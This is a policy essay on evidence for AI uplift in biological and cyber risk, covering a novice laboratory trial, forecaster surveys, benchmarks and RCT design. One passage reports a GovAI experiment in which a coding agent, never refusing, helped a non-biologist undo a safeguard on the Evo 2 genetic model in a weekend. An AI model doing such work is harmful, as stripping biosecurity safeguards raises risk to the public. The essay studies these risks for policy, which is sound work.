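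Righetti expects a stronger connection between laboratory success and risk. In his model, the AI system raises graduates' laboratory success by ten percentage points and the yearly risk by 0.85 points. FRI's respondents estimated a rise in risk of 0.4 points for an improvement twice as large. Much of this gap comes from his further assumptions about other groups and about how many people would try. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes in his model, the risk also rises by about 0.4 points, but for half the improvement that FRI's respondents considered.

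Few respondents expected anything like a fivefold effect soon. After learning the 2025 result, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI group if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. One person in a group of 77 is 1.3 percentage points, so most of these forecasts were roughly the 2025 result plus one or two people. They may be right, but FRI notes that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and the same people might now be underestimating AI's effect in the laboratory too.

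They think a fivefold effect is so unlikely that they can't expect to learn much from repeating the trial. For example, someone who puts the risk at 0.3% and the chance of a fivefold result at 5% would raise her estimate of the risk to 0.7% if it happened and lower it to about 0.28% if it didn't. On the measure from FRI's 2023 project, learning the result would be worth about 0.5% as much to her as consulting a perfect oracle. The best question for the median sceptic in that project was worth 9.5%. A large effect would be what Rosenberg and colleagues called a red flag.

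Even if the forecasts for 2030 are right, another trial of the same size wouldn't confirm them, because a difference of eight or nine successes with AI against five without it would be far from statistically significant.

### Why the second survey showed more agreement

In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates of the 2028 risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When FRI asked again, its respondents' estimates covered a much narrower range. FRI suggests that they converged because people had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. If so, the trial reduced disagreement, which months of argument in the 2022 tournament and weeks of it in the 2023 project had not done.

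FRI gave people the results and the forecasts at the same time, which makes it hard to tell why they changed their minds. The results are evidence about the world, and other people's forecasts may contain evidence too, since a virologist could reasonably defer to 30 superforecasters about probabilities. But people also move towards the middle because they don't like being the odd one out, or because they have never thought hard about whether a risk is 0.005% or 0.1% and are glad of a hint. That would produce agreement without anyone having learned much about epidemics.

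There is some reason to credit the trial, because participants in the 2022 tournament also saw other teams' forecasts, and the gap on AI extinction stayed wide. But many of them had held firm views on that question for years. Fewer people have a settled view on the exact probability of an outbreak in 2028, so forecasters might be easier to sway on it.

Twelve of the 77 also didn't answer the second survey, and dropouts can narrow the spread of forecasts even if nobody changes their mind. If five people put the risk at 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, and the first and last leave, the range shrinks from 10,000-fold to tenfold. Losing 12 people from 77 would affect the middle half of the forecasts much less, and would narrow it only if those 12 tended to hold extreme views. Comparing only the 65 people who answered both surveys removes this problem. But even among those 65, people who gave a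 careless extreme answer the first time will often give a more ordinary one the second time, whatever they have seen in between.

A better design would randomly assign forecasters to see the trial's results, the other forecasts, both or neither. If those who saw only the results converged, the convergence could be attributed to the trial. Four groups drawn from 77 people would have only about 19 each, so FRI would need a larger panel, but the survey would still cost far less than another laboratory trial.

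### Did forecasters ignore the virology test?

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, FRI's study from early 2025, the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the top team on the VCT. The first survey's median of 0.3% fits poorly with that increase, because o3 had already matched the top team when the new panel responded. The laboratory trial can't explain the discrepancy, since these respondents gave their forecasts before they knew its results.

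This suggests that people ignored the condition once AI had met it, but it doesn't prove that any individual did, because FRI had asked different people. Superforecasters, who had thought the test less important than the experts did, also made up slightly more of the new panel (39%) than of the old one (32%).

The two surveys may also have used different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute described the outcome in the earlier one as an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while the later one also counted $1 trillion of damage and explicitly included accidents. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, however, the earlier survey had the damage threshold too. A broader definition makes the event more likely, so it should have raised the later estimates and doesn't help to explain the low median.

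Both panels started at a risk of 0.3% and reacted almost identically to evidence of what novices can do in a laboratory. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. In the later one, the median forecaster put it at 1.3% if half of the AI group completed the core tasks. If the later panel had simply cared less about AI, we would expect a weaker reaction here too. It seems more likely that its members didn't treat a high score on a written test as a sign that novices had become capable.

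If that was their reason, the trial supports them. An expert who had raised her estimate to 1.5% because of the VCT now has separate evidence that could justify lowering it. People had access to a model that had passed the test, and it didn't make them much more successful. How far she should lower her estimate depends on whom she was worried about. If she thought a high-scoring model would mainly help trained biologists, she has learned very little, because no trained biologists took part.

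### How an optimist and a pessimist can read the trial

An optimist can point out that the participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials, legal cover, pay, and AI models without their usual safety filters. An attacker would have to arrange most of this himself without being noticed. About 95% of the AI group still failed, and the tasks were separate exercises, some of them simpler than the real work. Torres says that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had called for studies of the link between access to information and real-world harm. This trial tested part of that link, and AI made no clear difference to the result.

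A pessimist can accept the trial's results and still worry, because it lasted only eight weeks, and respondents to Righetti's survey thought a science graduate's chances were far better after a year than after three months. The trial also tested old models on people who were new to using them. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti says that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial run soon after a model's release could understate what the model will eventually do. He also says in the Hindustan Times article that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded.

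His last point is about the starting level of risk, not uplift. A small ratio matters more when the baseline is higher. If the internet group's 6.6% applied to the 20 million science graduates in his model, about 1.3 million of them could do this work without AI. At 1.42 times, the share would rise to 9.4%, adding more than half a million people. This calculation is too simple, because the graduates in his model have to make influenza, which is harder, and his own figure for them is 1%. The optimist will reply that hardly any of these extra people would want to hurt anyone, which no laboratory trial can settle.

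Optimists and pessimists also draw different lessons from the contrast with computer-based tasks, where a later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found novices about four times as accurate with AI as without it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, concludes that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. Optimists can take this to mean that the barrier that matters, the physical one, remains. The post also suggests that a novice could design the work with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, which supports the pessimists' view.

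In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site presents the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and promises to repeat the trial. Torres thinks newer models make fewer of the errors that held people back in molecular cloning. If he is right, the next trial should show improvement in that task first. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that would matter for policy. If the groups were the same size as before and five people in the internet group succeeded, that gain would mean about 17 successes with AI, which would be statistically significant and hard for an optimist to attribute to luck. Six or seven successes with AI would leave both Torres's and Righetti's views unchanged.

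## Which cruxes the evidence of 2026 has left unresolved

Active Site's trial ruled out a large effect of mid-2025 AI models on novices' success in the laboratory. It couldn't show why the effect was small, whether trained people would have gained more, or whether newer models would do better. Several studies published in 2026 address those questions but don't settle them. There is hardly any new evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, and no test of AI can measure that number.

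### Do written tests predict laboratory skill?

In February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a much larger effect for work on a computer. Researchers from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and elsewhere gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests. Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

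The researchers report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Their headline figure of 4.16 times seems to be a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), because it is larger than the rise in accuracy and they give a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87 for the odds ratio. The rise in accuracy is still far more than the 1.42 times that Active Site estimated for a typical laboratory task.

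On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. The marking somewhat exaggerates the ratio between the two novice scores. Participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, so someone who got most of a question right scored nothing, and any improvement over a control score close to zero looks large. But the AI group also did better on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers.

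AI may have helped less in the laboratory because it is useful mainly for finding information. On one of the eight tests, a long virology problem, novices with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without it. The researchers suspect that AI lost its advantage because they had given everyone the key published paper, though an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test. In Active Site's trial, the internet group had eight weeks to search for information, which may have been long enough to catch up.

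Novices also don't get the best out of the models. On most of the tests where researchers could compare them, the best model working alone outscored novices using AI. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5%, and novices with AI 25.3%. That test is probably the written test closest to molecular cloning, the one laboratory task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Novices did better when they deferred to the models, but most tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models.

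Deferring to a model is a good strategy only if its advice is right. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts of Active Site's trial to see what the models had told participants. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

The worried side takes this to mean that a more accurate model might have produced a different result. A sceptic can reply that tacit knowledge could still be a major barrier, since a novice who gets correct advice may be unable to follow it. SecureBio isn't a neutral party either, as it helped create the VCT and run the computer-based study.

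The transcripts could help separate the two explanations. If people who received correct advice on a step succeeded much more often than those who received wrong advice, the models' errors probably mattered. But more capable participants may also ask better questions and so get better advice. A fairer test would be to randomly assign some novices to get advice that specialists had checked and corrected. If those novices failed as often as everyone else, the sceptics would be right about hand skills. If they did much better, we should expect uplift to grow as models become more accurate.

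Other laboratory evidence is slight. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It lists an Anthropic trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group tended to do better. Groups that small can't show much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which tried out its protocol on volunteers, argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical tests and should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The transcripts from Active Site's trial partly support this view, because they explain the failures better than the success rates do. But a government that wants to know whether AI has doubled the number of capable people still needs the success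 rates.

### Do novices matter most, or people with some training?

Even if AI never helps complete beginners much, it could raise the risk by helping people who already have some relevant skill. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields.

Written trials give this idea some support. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points out of ten and that of students by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a clearer result in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written task with AI, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even their best plans weren't fully workable.

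*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI reached equivalent judgements about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both companies think their models give meaningful help to users with some technical background (Anthropic's CB-1 threshold) but can't replace an expert for someone trying to develop a novel catastrophic weapon (CB-2). Anthropic also says its safeguards make the catastrophic biological risk "very low but not negligible". These are developers' judgements of their own products, and a sceptic will object that nobody has checked them in laboratory experiments.

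*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, suggests one reason why training might matter. It tests AI agents on 20 decisions about what to do next, taken from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. The scores are harder to interpret, because each agent tried each task only once and a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one.

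In a GovAI experiment in March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to undo a safeguard on Evo 2, a publicly available AI model trained on genetic data. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that this took one weekend and that the agent never refused. A biologist had needed several weeks to do something similar.

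The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) called this a new kind of uplift study. Earlier studies mostly tested whether a chatbot could help people do biology themselves. In this study, the agent did nearly all the difficult technical work, so its user had much less to learn.

One person's experience without a control group is weak evidence of how much the agent helped. The biologist had also done the work before the release of a publication that made the task easier. The altered model improved clearly on the data used to alter it, but its improvement on new data wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues think the risk from this model is probably low, because better ones are already public. *Five Things* goes beyond the evidence in claiming that the agent got around the protections to generate new viruses. The experiment measured only how well the model predicted genetic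 sequences, and nobody did laboratory work.

RAND's tests of seven language models working as agents had more mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that many of the models scored around 80% when asked which biological software performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could operate two such programs, but not reliably. Models with private weights also refused many requests, unlike the agent in GovAI's experiment.

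Lee and colleagues gave some agents more biological detail, to imitate a more knowledgeable user, and this didn't reliably improve the results. That is some evidence against the idea that expertise makes AI more useful. But the extra detail didn't always address the agents' errors, and a real expert could have stepped in when something went wrong.

The size of each group matters too. In Righetti's risk model, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 0.29% if AI gives laboratory help only to biologists with doctorates, and to 0.57% if it gives that help only to science graduates. But the model covers only known viruses, and part of the worry about skilled people is that they might make something worse than those.

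A laboratory trial with trained biologists working outside their speciality would be the best evidence on this crux, and nobody seems to have published one. It would need far fewer people than a trial with novices. Suppose AI makes people one and a half times as likely to succeed. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 7.5% with it, a trial needs almost 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 50% of trained biologists succeed without AI and 75% with it, 58 people in each group are enough.

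A clear gain among trained biologists in such a trial should sway sceptics who think AI can't help because beginners lack hand skills, since trained biologists already have them. If they gained nothing, the worried side could no longer dismiss Active Site's result by saying the study tested the wrong people.

### Would newer models change the result?

Trials on people take months to run and publish, and AI developers release new models in the meantime. At an expert meeting in June 2025, one participant complained that research shaping that year's policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

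Old models are only part of the problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies in biology and other fields. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) normally assumes that everyone in the treatment group gets the same treatment and that nobody in the control group gets it. Both assumptions are hard to meet when the treatment is AI, because developers update their models during a study and AI has become part of the ordinary tools that a control group uses. People are also getting better at using AI, so the same model might help next year's participants more than this year's.

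The computer-based study of novices had both problems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through, and the organisers let participants use it, though only 11% did, with no significant effect on the results. The organisers also had to tell the control group how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. As fewer people search without AI, we learn less from an internet-only control group about what an attacker could otherwise do.

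Reflection, which makes the Beam model, used a different baseline, the rival model Kimi K3. In the small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices used one of the two models to write hypothetical plans for reconstructing a virus. This comparison can help Reflection judge whether releasing Beam would make the world more dangerous. But if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single trial revealing it. Reflection's result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

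The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested remedies including standard tasks, shared rules for control groups and a fixed version of the model for each study. Fixing the version makes a trial's result easier to interpret, but it also means the model will be out of date when the result appears.

No completed repeat of Active Site's trial seems to have appeared by December 2026. Reflection says it is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models. Other trials may be under way or finished without being public, since the interviewees didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, for commercial or security reasons.

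The indirect evidence on newer models is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those in the trial, but the best agents on LabBench still met fewer than half of the criteria. Optimists about the risk can argue that today's models are still poor at deciding what to do next, while pessimists can argue that the errors that held novices back in 2025 are already disappearing.

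There is no new forecast of laboratory uplift either. In the closest recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median estimate for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, and for 2100 it was 2% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The experts evidently think better models would be much more dangerous, but the question covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the forecasts don't show how much of that danger comes from helping people in the laboratory.

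In a repeat trial, the molecular cloning results would matter most. A trial of the same size would have more than an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% from the internet group's 18%. A third group using mid-2025 models, if they are still available, would show how much of any improvement came from better models and how much from people's greater skill in using them.

If the cloning success rate stayed near 18% even though the advice had become accurate, the worried side would have to give more weight to practical skill. If it rose to 40%, sceptics could no longer treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit on what chatbots can teach.

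### How many people would try?

In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, brought together more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. The published account of the meeting contains no estimate of how many people would try.

The participants broadly agreed that AI is changing biological risk and that tests are falling behind the models. Some emphasised chatbots that make knowledge available to more people, while others were more concerned about specialised tools in the hands of sophisticated groups. Some cautioned that tacit knowledge and unreliable data still limit what anyone can do with AI. The account leaves out how many people held each view and whether anybody changed their mind.

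The experts agreed more about what to do. They favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards on models, screening of DNA orders, monitoring, and preparation for an outbreak. People can support these measures without agreeing on how many attackers there are. Screening that stopped half of all attempts would halve the risk from them, whether that risk was 0.1% or 1% a year. But it would prevent ten times as many epidemics at 1%, so the number of attackers still affects how much screening is worth.

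Teran relied on expert interviews rather than a meeting, and also gives no number. Teran considers uplift studies much more informative than written benchmarks, but several interviewees thought the field had concentrated on producing test results before deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, lists a rapid new testing programme among its policy options. Even a clear test result wouldn't settle whether a government should restrict a model, because that depends partly on how many of the people the model helps would want to attack anyone.

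Would-be attackers may also give up if a model refuses to help, but researchers have found very different rates of refusal. RAND's agents met frequent refusals, while Lukosiute met none. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The participants also knew they were doing legitimate research, and someone planning a crime might worry more about being noticed.

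The Forecasting Research Institute asked a related question in its 2026 survey. The median expert thought it 62% likely that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and less often mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon. But the most likely cause of an event that kills 50 people may not be the most likely cause of an epidemic that kills 100,000.

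AI companies could provide some evidence on intent by counting the users who persistently seek help with biological weapons and checking whether the number grows as models improve. The count would include students, novelists and people testing the safeguards, and it would miss anyone careful enough to use a model on their own computer. Following up a sample of cases would therefore be more informative. If almost none of those users had taken any practical step, such as looking for equipment, sceptics could reasonably attribute most of the requests to curiosity. If the police found several serious plots each year, the worried side would have much better evidence than the handful of historical cases that Righetti had to rely on.

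### Cybercrime as a comparison

Disputes over AI uplift might be easier to resolve for cybercrime, because incidents are common enough to count, but no project comparable to FRI's seems to have looked for the cruxes. The nearest equivalent is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses expert estimates to model the expected yearly losses from several kinds of attack, with and without AI.

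In these models, the AI available at the time increased the risk in nearly every scenario. The largest increase was for phishing by the least capable attackers. Otherwise, the researchers saw no strong relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them, so whether novices or trained people matter most is open here too. Some of the estimates came from language models playing experts, and the researchers didn't set out to find what evidence would change anyone's mind.

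Forecasts about cybercrime can at least be scored within a few years. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. But if losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion by then. A total of $70 billion would therefore match the median forecast for rapid progress, but it would also be a slowdown from the recent trend.

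The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies increasingly report attackers using their models, but that incident reports rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend. Counting these attacks is not enough to measure uplift, because investigators would also need to know how many would have succeeded without AI.
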